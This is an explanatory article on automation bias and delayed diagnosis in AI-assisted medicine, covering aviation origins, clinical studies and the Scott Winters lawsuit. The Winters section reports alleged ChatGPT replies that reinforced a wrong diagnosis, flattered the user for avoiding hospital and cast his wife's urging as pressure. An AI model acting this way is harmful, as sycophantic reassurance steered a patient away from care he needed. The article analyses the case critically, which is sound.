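# Automation bias and delayed diagnosis in AI-assisted medicine

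## What is automation bias, and how can it delay a diagnosis?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output without enough checking, even when other evidence contradicts it. It affects pilots using flight computers and doctors using software that reads scans or heart tracings. A wrong diagnosis can do harm long after someone accepts it, because it affects how doctors and patients interpret what happens next. If the patient gets worse, that may look like the expected course of the diagnosed disease, while the real disease goes untreated.

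Researchers divide the resulting mistakes into two kinds. The first, a commission error, is following wrong automated advice. Many machines that record an electrocardiogram (ECG), a tracing of the heart's electrical activity, also suggest a diagnosis. *Black Box Warning*, an article about language models in infectious-disease medicine, cites a study in which clinicians accepted computers' mistaken diagnoses of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Some patients then received unnecessary rhythm drugs and blood thinners.

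An omission error occurs when a person fails to act because the automated system did not prompt them to. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment with ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service. When the AI did not mark a cancer, the readers found it less often with the AI's help than without it.

### From cockpits to clinics

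The idea of automation bias comes from aviation research in the 1990s. Airlines had given more and more work to flight computers, which calculated fuel-efficient routes, navigated and watched for faults, partly in the hope of removing human error. In *Automation*, her final report on a research agreement with NASA, the psychologist Linda Skitka argued that such aids can also cause a new kind of error.

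One of her experiments put 80 undergraduates through simulated flights. They kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, watched a set of gauges, and pressed a button whenever they passed a marked point on a map. Half had a monitoring aid that announced events and recommended responses. The experimenters warned these students that the aid could be wrong but the gauges were always right. The aid stayed silent on six of the 100 events, and students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. On six other events, the aid recommended something that the gauges or the map contradicted. Students followed these recommendations 3.92 times on average, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

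The students guessed that the aid was right about 82% of the time, when it was actually right 94% of the time, but underestimating it did little to protect them from its errors. They still performed better overall than the students who worked alone, with about 89 correct responses out of 100 against 84. The aid helped on most events and did harm on the few where it failed. This makes automation bias hard to deal with, because removing the aid would have eliminated the errors it caused but brought back a larger number that it had prevented.

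The same problem appeared in medicine with clinical decision support, software that gives clinicians alerts or advice about a particular patient. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, had 120 medical students prescribe drugs on a simulated hospital system. Correct alerts reduced the number of dangerous prescriptions that the students let through, but faulty alerting raised it above the level with no alerts. Lyell and colleagues also point out that checking can fail because people never look at the evidence that would expose the error, or because they look at all of it and follow the machine anyway, which human-factors researchers describe as looking but not seeing.

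People often confuse automation bias with automation complacency, a related idea. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) defines complacency as poor monitoring of an automated system, especially a highly reliable one. For example, a radiologist who has seen the software read a thousand scans correctly, and now only glances at the ones it leaves unmarked, is complacent. A doctor shows automation bias by accepting the software's wrong reading despite having a blood test that contradicts it.

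Parasuraman and Manzey's *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experimental work, describes complacency and automation bias as different manifestations of overlapping phenomena. It found that complacency appears when several tasks compete for a person's attention, and that lapses of attention also contribute to automation bias. Experts and novices were both susceptible, and simple practice did not eliminate complacency.

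### Diagnostic error and delay

Diagnostic error here means a failure to establish an accurate and timely explanation of the patient's health problem or to communicate that explanation to the patient. This definition comes from *Improving Diagnosis in Health Care* (2015), a report by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science and medicine. What counts as timely depends on the disease. Some diagnoses reasonably take weeks or months, while others must be made within minutes or hours.

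A delayed diagnosis is a correct diagnosis made later than the available evidence allowed. AHRQ's survey of research on diagnostic safety describes an older scheme that separates delayed diagnoses from wrong ones, where another diagnosis was made before the correct one, and from missed ones, where no diagnosis was ever made. In practice the categories overlap, since a wrong diagnosis is a common cause of delay. The definition refers to available evidence because some diseases, as *Role of communicating diagnostic uncertainty in the safety-netting process* notes, present atypically or are undetectable in their early stages, and a doctor who could not have known has not necessarily done anything wrong.

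Such errors were common before AI chatbots arrived. *Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients* (Marx, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the records of 347 adults admitted to internal medicine at five Swiss hospitals in 2022. ChatGPT was released only in the last weeks of that year. The study found at least one diagnostic error in 52 patients (15%, 95% confidence interval 11.6% to 19.1%). Earlier studies of inpatients had reported rates from 5% to 23%.

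The Swiss figure depends a good deal on judgement. The two reviewing doctors at first disagreed about 48 patients and, after discussion, classified 32 of those cases as errors, so a stricter panel might have counted fewer. One cause, in 40 of the 52 patients, was that their doctors failed to consider the correct diagnosis or considered it late. Another, in 26, was that they gave too much weight to a competing diagnosis.

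Doctors' standard defence against fixing on one explanation is the differential diagnosis, a list of the conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms, usually ranked by likelihood. The doctor works through the list by asking questions, examining the patient and ordering tests. Premature closure means ending that search after finding a plausible diagnosis. Diagnostic momentum is the way a provisional diagnosis becomes accepted as people repeat it from one encounter or record to the next, for example when later notes drop the word "possible". *Primer 3*, a 2025 teaching text from the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), describes it as a diagnosis that begins without adequate evidence and then passes from one provider and care setting to another.

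A red-flag symptom, one that calls for prompt examination because it may signal serious disease, ought to interrupt this. A familiar example is a rash that does not fade when a parent presses a glass against it, which can mean meningococcal infection.

Safety-netting is telling a patient what to expect, what the warning signs are, and when to return if symptoms do not resolve. Friedemann Smith, Lunn and colleagues (2022), in *Optimising GPs' communication of advice to facilitate patients' self-care and prompt follow-up*, trace the term to Roger Neighbour. In 1987, he proposed that a general practitioner (GP) making a preliminary diagnosis should ask what will happen if it is right, how they would know if it is wrong, and what they would do then. Most primary-care consultations end without a definitive diagnosis, and GPs often wait to see whether symptoms develop or fade. Friedemann Smith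 and colleagues warn that this "test of time" puts patients at risk unless the GP also provides safety-netting.

### Three kinds of AI

Image readers are AI systems that analyse X-rays, mammograms, CT scans or live colonoscopy video and mark suspicious areas or assign a score. ECG software does a similar job with the heart's electrical signals. These systems have been studied the most. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) covers 140 studies of clinicians working with AI, 88 of them on diagnostic interpretation. About 86% of the 140 studies reported favourable results, but mostly on short-term measures such as accuracy on a set of cases. Few tracked patient outcomes.

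Decision support for clinicians uses more of the patient's record. Older systems alert clinicians to a drug interaction or a risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Newer ones use large language models (LLMs), such as those behind ChatGPT, which are trained on text and answer in ordinary language. A doctor can describe a case to an LLM and get a differential diagnosis with reasons.

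Sánchez hypothesizes that an LLM's diagnosis is harder to check than an image reader's mark. A radiologist can look at the spot an image reader marks on a mammogram, but checking a diagnosis that an LLM has written in fluent prose takes much the same reasoning as working it out from scratch. This hypothesis fits AHRQ's description of the clinician's job as changing from making decisions to reviewing a machine's output.

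The third kind is the chatbot that patients use themselves. A patient types in symptoms and gets a likely cause, often with advice about whether to see a doctor. The model may be the same one a hospital uses, but there is no clinician to do a physical examination or order a blood test. A patient who accepts a reassuring answer may never have the examination or test that would show it was wrong.

### How a wrong output becomes a late diagnosis

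The route from a machine's mistake to a patient's harm has five steps.

1. The system gives a wrong or incomplete output. It may name the wrong disease, or name a real one and leave out a second, or mark nothing on a scan that has a tumour in it. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes how this can happen with a system that is usually reliable. Faced with a patient unlike those in its training data, the software may not fail in any visible way, and may instead produce a confident and mistaken estimate that the risk of cancer is low.

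2. A clinician or a patient accepts the output. The same article reports that automation bias seems to be strongest when the machine's verdict is that a case is normal. Acceptance can also be hard to observe. In *The effect of erroneous computer interpretation of ECGs on resident decision making*, an experiment that used a single ECG, an erroneous computer reading had no effect on how trainee doctors interpreted the tracing. It nonetheless made them more likely to recommend a procedure to restore blood flow to the heart.

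3. Later symptoms look like part of the accepted condition. A new pain becomes a complication of the known illness, or a side effect of the drug for it. Doctors do this with their own diagnoses as well, for reasons that have little to do with computers.

4. Nobody examines the patient again. With an explanation already in hand, a further test seems to have no purpose, and each visit that ends without one adds another entry to the record under the same heading.

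5. The patient loses a chance of treatment. How much this costs depends on the disease. A week may make no difference to a slow-growing tumour, and an hour can matter in a stroke.

Most of this sequence can happen without AI. One of the Swiss patients had lived independently until a fall, after which a brain scan suggested possible vascular dementia, a decline in thinking caused by poor blood supply to the brain. Two weeks later the patient came to hospital with worsening cognition, and the emergency team decided against a repeat scan. The next morning, during physiotherapy, the patient twice froze and twitched. Several days later, after a second scan and a spinal tap, a recording of the brain's electrical activity pointed to epilepsy, and the patient improved rapidly on an anti-seizure drug. Marx and colleagues listed giving too much weight to a competing diagnosis as one cause of the delay.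 AI can supply the first step in such a sequence, and can do so for a great many patients at once.

The chain of events that delays a diagnosis can be interrupted at any step. In this case, the doctors interrupted it late, by continuing to test as the patient kept deteriorating. In other cases, a radiologist may look at the image and overrule the software, or a patient whose GP explained the warning signs may come back on the third day and be examined. The National Academies call a failure in the diagnostic process a "near miss" if a later step corrects it before it leads to a diagnostic error.

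A wrong diagnosis that goes uncorrected does not always cause harm, since the symptoms may resolve by themselves. In hospital, where people are already ill, it usually does. Of the 52 Swiss patients with a diagnostic error, 43 were harmed by it, five of them suffering major harm such as death, permanent disability or a life-threatening event.

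## What does such a delay look like in a real patient?

Scott Winters, a Florida pastor in his fifties, had spent more than five weeks asking ChatGPT about dizzy spells when blood clots blocked arteries in both his lungs and nearly killed him on 13 July 2025. As CBS News reported in *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* (2026), he sued ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco on 22 July 2026. He alleges that the chatbot gave him a wrong diagnosis and discouraged him from seeking treatment.

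His complaint, Tech Justice Law's *Scott Winters v. OpenAI, Inc*, quotes many of the messages, so a reader can follow the alleged delay almost step by step. Everything in the timeline below is one side's allegation.

### From the first dizzy spell to the embolism

Winters's health problems began in 2022. He saw several doctors who, his lawyers write, largely dismissed his symptoms, and he spent many hours researching them online. In 2024 he was diagnosed with small intestinal bacterial overgrowth (an excess of bacteria in the small bowel) and chronic prostatitis (a long-lasting prostate condition). He started using ChatGPT that June, mostly for questions about geography, politics and the Bible. When he asked in October why part of his thigh went numb, ChatGPT listed possible causes and advised him to consult a healthcare provider. By early 2025 it was giving him diet plans and supplement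 doses for what it called his "gut-pelvic loop".

Winters had his first dizzy spell at home on the evening of 4 June 2025. He typed in his blood pressure readings and asked about Parkinson's disease and multiple system atrophy, a rare degenerative disease that can affect movement and blood pressure. The reply mentioned a neurologist in passing, but also ruled out some conditions and described his vital signs as normal.

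Four days later he had a worse spell while preaching and had to leave the pulpit and end the service. Church staff called an emergency crew, who examined him and told him his condition appeared stable. Back at home, he described the episode to ChatGPT and got advice to take it easy and an assurance that his symptoms would improve.

Winters took leave from the church. He was now dizzy so often that he spent most of his time in a recliner, and he asked ChatGPT which medicines might help. ChatGPT called his condition dysautonomia, a disorder of the autonomic nervous system, which regulates heart rate, blood pressure and digestion. It mentioned medicines he could take "with a skilled provider", but said that he could probably recover without any and that he was already doing "90% of what a dysautonomia-aware clinic would recommend". The complaint gives no date for this exchange, but its order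 of events suggests that the exchange took place within days of the church service.

After that, according to the complaint, ChatGPT fitted each new symptom to an explanation that Winters had already accepted. It attributed the dizziness that kept returning after the church service to his nervous system "recalibrating". On 10 June he tried to get up to use the bathroom, and the room spun so badly that he crawled there. Lying on the floor afterwards, he photographed the distance back to his recliner and asked how to reach it safely. ChatGPT told him how to scoot across the floor, then advised him to recline, drink, breathe and avoid food for about an hour. Although being unable to walk to the bathroom was a marked change from feeling dizzy, ChatGPT did not reconsider the diagnosis.

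ChatGPT described further spells, now called "crashes", as stages in a "healing arc". Because worsening symptoms now counted as part of recovery, the diagnosis became very hard to disprove. Around the end of June, Winters received a message saying he was "nowhere near the count or depth" of episodes that leads to being permanently bedbound. His lawyers write that ChatGPT set the threshold for a serious condition at eight to ten more episodes.

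Fear and worried friends commonly lead sick people to see a doctor, but the replies Winters received gave him reasons to discount both. When he wrote that he was afraid, the reply attributed the fear to his limbic system, a part of the brain involved in emotion, "rehearsing the worst-case scenario". When he reported that people at church thought he was crazy for not going to hospital, he was told that he was being "incredibly brave" and that most people did not understand his approach.

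Winters did notice one contradiction. ChatGPT had first discouraged him from taking medicines, but later it offered plans for taking hydroxyzine, nortriptyline and Lexapro, drugs used for anxiety or depression. When he asked why the advice had changed, ChatGPT answered that his nervous system had first needed to settle on its own and that he was now past the acute stage. The diagnosis again went unchanged.

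Hours before the emergency, Winters told ChatGPT about his last new symptom, tenderness in his groin, along with odd twinges elsewhere in his body. A clot in a deep vein of the leg or pelvis can cause such tenderness before part of it breaks off and travels to the lungs. ChatGPT's reply described the tenderness as "very likely another minor piece of the long story" of his sensitive gut and pelvic floor. This explanation was older than the dysautonomia one and grew out of conditions his doctors really had diagnosed. Winters therefore had two accepted explanations that together could account for symptoms in most of his body.

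On the morning of 13 July he became short of breath, with severe chest pain, palpitations and vomiting, and called 911. Scans at the hospital showed massive clots in both lungs. He had a pulmonary embolism, in which a clot carried in the blood lodges in the lung's arteries, and it had strained the right side of his heart.

Two doctors at the hospital doubted that Winters had dysautonomia, the label he had arrived with. One did not think he had it at all and described it as "self-diagnosed from the internet". The other, more mildly, called it "less likely a diagnosis". Both already knew about the clots, which gave them an advantage over anyone who saw Winters in June.

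ChatGPT's memory feature may have helped carry the label from one conversation to the next. OpenAI had expanded the feature in April 2025 to draw on a user's past chats, and Winters had left it switched on. His lawyers list stored details including his "complex health challenges" and his habit of tracking everything meticulously. Diagnostic momentum in a hospital involves several clinicians, whereas here a single system may have both produced the label and carried it forward. Chat models also tend to go along with a diagnosis already in the conversation.

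### Two routes to the same clots

The complaint describes two different ways in which the advice could have harmed Winters, and it moves between them without separating them.

In the first account, sitting still caused the clots. Blood moves slowly through the legs of someone who barely walks, which makes clotting more likely. According to Winters's lawyers, his hospital doctors concluded that his lack of mobility had caused the embolism. Quartz summarised the allegation more cautiously, writing that a physician had attributed the clots "in part" to inactivity. On this account, there may have been no embolism to find in early June. The dizziness would have had some other cause, which the complaint never identifies, and the harm would have come from following wrong advice, which is a commission error.

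In the second, the clots were there from early on. The same doctors reportedly said that the symptoms Winters took for dysautonomia were "possibly caused by a series of smaller pulmonary embolisms" before the large one. Winters favours this version. In a Tech Justice Law press release, *Pastor Seeks Accountability After ChatGPT Allegedly Discouraged Him From Seeking Medical Care*, he says he had serious symptoms of an embolism for six weeks and that ChatGPT attributed them to something else. If he is right, and a test in June would have found the small clots, this was a delayed diagnosis in the strict sense. The emergency crew who judged him stable on 8 June would then also have missed them.

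Both accounts could be partly true, with small clots early on and more after weeks in the recliner. But immobility cannot explain the first dizzy spell, because Winters was still up and working then, and he stood in the pulpit four days later. According to the complaint, he stayed in the recliner partly because moving around made him feel faint. ChatGPT approved of his keeping still, which may have kept him there longer, but he would have spent some of that time in the chair anyway because of the dizziness.

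How to prevent a similar case depends on which explanation is right. Advice to keep moving his legs might have helped him even with the wrong diagnosis if immobility was to blame, but if the early spells were small emboli, someone had to question the diagnosis.

### How far the complaint can be trusted

Winters's lawyers wrote the complaint to win a case, and they chose their quotations from several hundred messages. They had an incentive to leave out replies in which ChatGPT urged him to see a doctor, and their own account hints at such replies. They write, and show on a graph, that the disclaimers directing him to a licensed professional "disappeared" as his trust grew. Yet the answer of 4 June mentioned a neurologist, and the later one about medicines mentioned a skilled provider. The complaint is also careless in places, and at one point refers to a "fatal injury" although Winters is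 alive.

The complaint states as fact that the groin tenderness was the onset of the embolism. This is medically plausible but needs checking, because none of the hospital notes quoted in the complaint connects the tenderness to the embolism.

The complaint also contains little information about other clinicians. Hydroxyzine, nortriptyline and Lexapro all require a prescription in the United States, but the complaint does not name anyone who prescribed them, make clear which of them Winters took, or describe any visit to a doctor between the emergency crew's examination and the embolism. If a doctor did see him in those weeks, the account of the delay would change considerably.

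Doctors' earlier dismissals make it harder to assign blame. Winters turned to the internet, and then to ChatGPT, after two years of appointments that had mostly not helped. Someone with that history may be slower to go to hospital whatever a chatbot tells him.

Nobody can know what would have happened in June 2025 without ChatGPT. Winters might have gone to hospital after crawling to the bathroom, particularly as his wife is a registered nurse and people at church were urging him to go. He might equally have stayed in the recliner with a search engine, reassured by an emergency crew who had told him that he appeared stable. Even a hospital visit might not have led to a scan of his lungs. There is a stronger case for blaming ChatGPT if, as his lawyers say, it repeatedly argued against the help that other people were recommending. They allege that it was still doing so on 14 July, the day after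 the embolism, when it encouraged him to avoid the rehabilitation programme his doctors had advised and described his wife's insistence as "pressure".

### OpenAI's response and the state of the case

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, responded that ChatGPT "is not a doctor" and that nobody should use it as a substitute for medical care, diagnosis or treatment. According to Quartz, he also said that the terms of service address this limitation and that newer versions are better at recognising when a user should seek professional help. OpenAI has since retired GPT-4o, the model Winters used, so his experience is weak evidence of how current models would respond to the same symptoms. It still bears on whether OpenAI was at fault in 2025.

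The appeal to the terms of service does not address the main complaint. A general warning that ChatGPT is not a doctor has little force if it then names a disease, suggests drugs and compares the user's home routine favourably with a clinic's. Winters's lawyers also point out that OpenAI changed its usage policy only on 29 October 2025, more than three months after the embolism, to prohibit using its products for personalised medical advice without a licensed professional's involvement.

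The suit makes eight legal claims, among them defective design, failure to warn, negligence and invasion of privacy. One of the negligence claims rests on California's ban on practising medicine without a licence. Winters is asking for damages and for court orders that would also affect other ChatGPT users. One would make ChatGPT end a conversation when the user needs immediate medical help. Another would require it to refuse all requests for diagnosis or treatment, and a third would suspend ChatGPT Health, a service OpenAI launched in January 2026, until independent auditors found it safe. A blanket refusal would have kept the word "dysautonomia" out of Winters's conversations, but it would also stop ChatGPT from suggesting a correct diagnosis to somebody whose doctors had missed it.

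The law firm ArentFox Schiff, in *AI in Health Care* (2026), describes the case as the first test of whether product liability and professional licensing laws can apply to decisions about a chatbot's design. An answer may take years. California has grouped many lawsuits over GPT-4o into one proceeding in San Francisco, the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (Tech Justice Law, *Case Update*). In July 2026, plaintiffs' lawyers told the judge that about two dozen suits could soon become 50 or more (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026).

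Eight state attorneys general have since filed suits against OpenAI, on 14 October, that include dangerous medical advice among the alleged harms, according to Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. No court appears to have ruled on Winters's own claims. If the case goes far enough for both sides to exchange evidence, the complete chat logs and medical records could settle some of the questions the complaint leaves open.

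### A sore throat, and two diagnoses that doctors missed

In a simpler case, Warren Tierney, who lives in Ireland, asked ChatGPT about a sore throat that would not go away. The chatbot told him that cancer was "highly unlikely". Doctors later found that he had stage-four oesophageal cancer, a cancer of the gullet that had spread to distant parts of his body.

"Highly unlikely" was probably correct for people with sore throats in general, because nearly all of them have something minor. But that estimate goes out of date if the symptom persists, since a sore throat that has lasted for weeks is more likely to be serious than one that began yesterday. A patient who has already accepted a reassuring answer also has less reason to ask again. It is impossible to tell from Tierney's story alone how much earlier his doctors could have found the cancer, or whether that would have changed his treatment.

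For other patients, a chatbot suggested the right diagnosis before doctors made it. Phoebe Tesoriere's doctors had missed the condition that was making her ill, and a chatbot suggested it to her. Marly Garnreiter, a young woman in France, had night sweats and itchy skin, but her early tests came back normal. ChatGPT suggested she might have blood cancer. She did not take this seriously at first, and months later doctors diagnosed Hodgkin lymphoma, a cancer of the lymphatic system.

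Winters accepted a wrong answer from a chatbot while people around him urged him to go to hospital, whereas Garnreiter set aside a right one after her tests had seemed to rule out serious disease. Always distrusting the chatbot would have helped Winters but not Garnreiter. In both cases, an earlier reassurance made the later warning easier to dismiss.

### Why these stories give no rate

The four cases in these two groups cannot show whether chatbots harm more patients than they help, and neither could forty collected in the same way. To calculate a rate, we would need to know how many people asked a chatbot about similar symptoms, including those to whom nothing newsworthy happened.

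Tech Justice Law cites an OpenAI figure of more than 230 million people a week asking ChatGPT for medical advice. Suppose one in a million of them received an answer that seriously delayed a diagnosis. That would be 230 people a week, or about 12,000 a year. If the rate were one in 100 million, there would still be about 120 a year, easily enough to account for the handful of cases reported in newspapers. The known cases are therefore compatible with both rates, although one is a hundred times the other. For the same reason, the known successes don't show how often ChatGPT helps.

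The cases that become public are also unrepresentative. A reporter has no story if a chatbot correctly calls a sore throat harmless, or if it suggests cancer to a healthy person who then worries for two weeks until a scan comes back normal. Such false alarms matter when judging a success like Garnreiter's. Night sweats usually have a less serious cause than lymphoma, so a chatbot that mentioned blood cancer to everyone who had them would be right about her but would needlessly frighten many others.

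Some of the worst failures probably go unnoticed. If someone dies of an embolism at home, the family may never check the chat history. Winters survived, kept his messages and found lawyers, but most patients diagnosed late will not have done all three.

The Swiss hospital study could report an error rate because its reviewers also examined the records of patients whose diagnoses had gone well. An equivalent study of chatbots would follow a defined group of people who had asked one about their symptoms, find out what each person had, and compare them with similar people who had not asked. Tests that give chatbots written cases can measure how often the advice is wrong, but they do not follow a patient who acts on that advice for five weeks.

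Case reports are better at showing that something can happen, and how. Doctors have long used them to spot possible rare drug side effects, which larger studies then confirm or rule out. Winters's case suggests that such studies could look for chatbots that revise their advice as symptoms change without changing the original diagnosis.

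## How often do clinicians follow a wrong AI diagnosis?

Experiments, unlike case reports, can measure how often clinicians follow a wrong AI diagnosis, because the researchers know which of the AI's answers are wrong. In several experiments, clinicians went along with wrong advice about half the time, though some groups hardly ever did and others nearly always did. The AI does not cause all of that agreement, since doctors working alone often get the same cases wrong. Some of the best-known studies could not distinguish errors caused by the AI from errors the doctors would have made anyway.

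### Radiologists and an invented AI

The most familiar figures come from mammography. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reported on 27 radiologists who read 50 mammograms with what they believed was a new AI system. They gave each mammogram a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious the findings look. The category helps decide whether a woman has a biopsy, another scan in a few months or nothing until her next routine screening, but it is not a diagnosis.

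The researchers controlled the suggestions themselves instead of using a real AI. The first ten were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

When the AI suggested the correct category, radiologists at every level of experience chose it about 80% of the time. When it suggested a wrong one, inexperienced readers were right 19.8% of the time, moderately experienced readers 24.8% and very experienced readers 45.5%. The very experienced group had only five members, who averaged more than 15 years of experience according to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). Inexperienced readers were also the most likely to follow the AI when it suggested an overly suspicious category, a mistake that in practice leads to needless biopsies.

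The gap between 80% and 20% may not be due to bad advice alone, because the two figures come from different mammograms, the first from those with a correct AI suggestion and the second from those with a wrong one. The researchers acknowledged that they had not measured how the radiologists performed without AI, the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging reported. If the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions were harder than the rest, the radiologists would have done worse on them anyway. Sánchez adds that 12 errors in 40 is far above the error rate of systems in clinical use. The experiment shows that even very experienced radiologists can be swayed, but the size of the effect in an ordinary screening clinic could be quite different.

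### ChatGPT with planted errors

In a more recent trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All of them had completed a 20-hour course on what LLMs can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically.

Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes, which are written or simulated patient cases used to test diagnostic performance. They could consult recommendations from GPT-4o, the model Winters used, or ignore them and rely on conventional references. The researchers randomly assigned half of the doctors to receive unaltered recommendations, and gave the rest recommendations with planted errors for three of the six vignettes.

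The doctors earned points for listing three plausible diagnoses, giving the findings for and against each, naming the most likely one and proposing next steps, according to *Trust or Verify* (2025), the trial's entry in the public AEA RCT Registry. Three physicians marked the answers without knowing which group they came from. Doctors who saw the unaltered advice scored 84.9% on average, and those who saw the flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Accuracy on the single most likely diagnosis was 90.5% with the unaltered advice and 76.1% with the flawed advice.

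These averages probably understate the effect of the planted errors on the cases that contained them, because they include the three cases in which both groups saw sound advice. If the two groups did equally well on those three, the errors lowered scores by about 28 points on each case that contained one. Consulting ChatGPT was also optional, and NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research, reports that about 70% of participants did so. Some doctors in the flawed-advice group may therefore never have read the errors.

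However, doctors could also lose points by listing weaker evidence or ordering the wrong test, so the score doesn't show how many adopted a planted diagnosis. The trial provides good evidence that flawed advice made trained doctors reason worse than sound advice did. It doesn't show how they would have done with no advice, because both groups had access to ChatGPT.

### Mistakes the doctors would have made anyway

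Researchers can measure how much agreement AI advice causes by generating it in every case and hiding it from the doctor in some. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) did this in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, with 13 family doctors in Madrid. Each doctor held 20 spoken consultations with simulated patients voiced by an LLM, using cases chosen for their difficulty. A separate AI assistant followed all 260 consultations and kept a running list of possible diagnoses in each, but the doctors could see the list in only 140, chosen at random.

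In this study, the errors were the assistant's own rather than planted. When doctors could see the assistant's suggestions, its main suggestion was wrong in 51 consultations, and the doctor's first diagnosis matched the error in 29 (57%). When the suggestions were hidden, the main suggestion was wrong in 47 consultations, and the doctor's diagnosis matched the error in 19 (40%).

In those 19 consultations the doctor could not have been following the AI. Presumably both reached the same wrong answer from the patient's symptoms. The doctor may also have influenced the AI, which heard only the conversation. A doctor who asked only about the stomach could have led it to a stomach complaint.

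After adjustment, seeing a wrong suggestion raised agreement with it by 17 percentage points (confidence interval −2.7 to +36.8). The difference was not statistically significant (P = .09), and the data are compatible with no effect or with quite a large one. If the 17-point estimate is correct, about three in ten of the matching errors came from seeing the suggestion, and the rest would have happened anyway. Attributing the full 57% to the AI would then overstate its effect roughly threefold.

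The assistant was useful on balance. The doctors' top three diagnoses included the correct one in 74.6% of consultations with visible suggestions, against 62.3% without. This result calls for some caution because Manuel Pinilla, one of the three researchers, is affiliated with Medsys AI, which makes the assistant. The doctors also could not look anything up, which made the consultations without AI harder than real ones. However, the team published its data and code, and a manufacturer would be unlikely to advertise the finding about wrong suggestions.

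Agreement with correct suggestions rose by about 18 percentage points, compared with about 17 for wrong ones. This assumes that the assistant's main suggestion was right in all the remaining consultations, where doctors matched it in 73 of 89 (82%) when they could see it and in 47 of 73 (64%) when they could not. A scoping review, *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, notes that clinicians agree with incorrect recommendations less often than with correct ones. This doesn't necessarily show that they can tell the two apart, because the doctors in Madrid showed a gap of about the same size when they saw no recommendations. They may have been better at the cases that the software also found easy.

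In a Swedish study of ear infections, *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* (Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues, 2025), 259 primary-care doctors and medical students served as their own controls. They diagnosed 21 photographs of children's eardrums without AI, then diagnosed them again with probabilities from an invented AI that was right on 18 photographs and wrong on three.

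With the AI's help, participants were right 83% of the time on the 18 photographs and 25% of the time on the three where its advice was wrong. This 58-point gap is similar to the one in the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. But the three photographs were harder even without the AI, when participants were right 41% of the time on them and 67% of the time on the rest. The wrong advice therefore lowered their accuracy on the three by 16 points, which is a serious loss but a small part of the 58. Differences in difficulty could also explain part of the gap in the mammography experiment, but nobody can check this without an unaided reading.

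Hedman and colleagues also counted how often participants changed their diagnoses after seeing the answer of an AI they had never used before. Participants initially diagnosed the three misleading photographs correctly 322 times, and they abandoned the correct answer 174 times (54%). When they were wrong and the AI was right, they switched to the correct answer in 784 of 1,530 cases (51%). The true share may be somewhat higher, because these counts imply a final accuracy of 78% on the 18 photographs, while the paper reports 83%. Some participants would also have changed their answers on a second look without any advice.

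The loss can be larger when an AI fails to flag something. Sánchez reports that in the British breast-screening experiment, the median reader detected 71% of the cancers the AI had missed when reading without it, but only 39% when reading with it. The experiment had only ten readers, and the researchers had included an unusually high number of AI errors in the 60 examinations.

### Does experience protect against it?

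Experienced clinicians usually resist wrong advice better than beginners do, but the size of the difference varies between studies. Two small studies from 2026 found a very large difference.

In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026), 20 radiology residents assessed 15 fictional breast cases from written reports. Each case had two versions, one with a sound AI estimate of the cancer risk and one with a misleading estimate, and each resident saw only one version. The study therefore compares sound and misleading estimates on the same cases, which makes the comparison cleaner than most.

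In the other study, *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (Leroy, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 21 clinicians reviewed the records of real children, half of them with software that highlighted relevant behaviours and suggested whether the child had autism.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers by level of experience.

| Study | Group | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
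| Dratsch and colleagues (BI-RADS category) | Inexperienced radiologists | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| | Very experienced radiologists | 82.3% | 45.5% |
| Hedman and colleagues (ear diagnosis) | Medical students | 83% | 17% |
| | Doctors with 11 or more years' experience | 87% | 36% |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues (choice of next step) | Residents in years 1–3 | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| | Residents in years 4–5 | 90.7% | 89.3% |
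| Leroy and colleagues (autism or not) | Clinicians still in training | 68.8% | 0% |
| | Fully trained clinicians | 56.3% | 66.7% |

The 0% is weaker evidence than it looks because it comes from only a handful of decisions. The software was wrong about just two of the eight children in the study. The fully trained clinicians did better with wrong suggestions than with right ones, probably by chance.

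The Swedish figures suggest that experienced doctors did better with bad advice largely because they knew more of the answers to begin with. On the three misleading photographs, the most experienced doctors fell from 56% correct to 36%, and the students from 35% to 17%, a similar drop in percentage points. The experienced doctors did hold on to their own judgement somewhat better, losing a little over a third of their correct answers while the students lost about half.

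Experience in the task may matter more than years in medicine. All the senior residents who resisted the misleading cancer estimates had completed a dedicated rotation in breast radiology. The study cannot separate the effect of that rotation from that of being further along in training.

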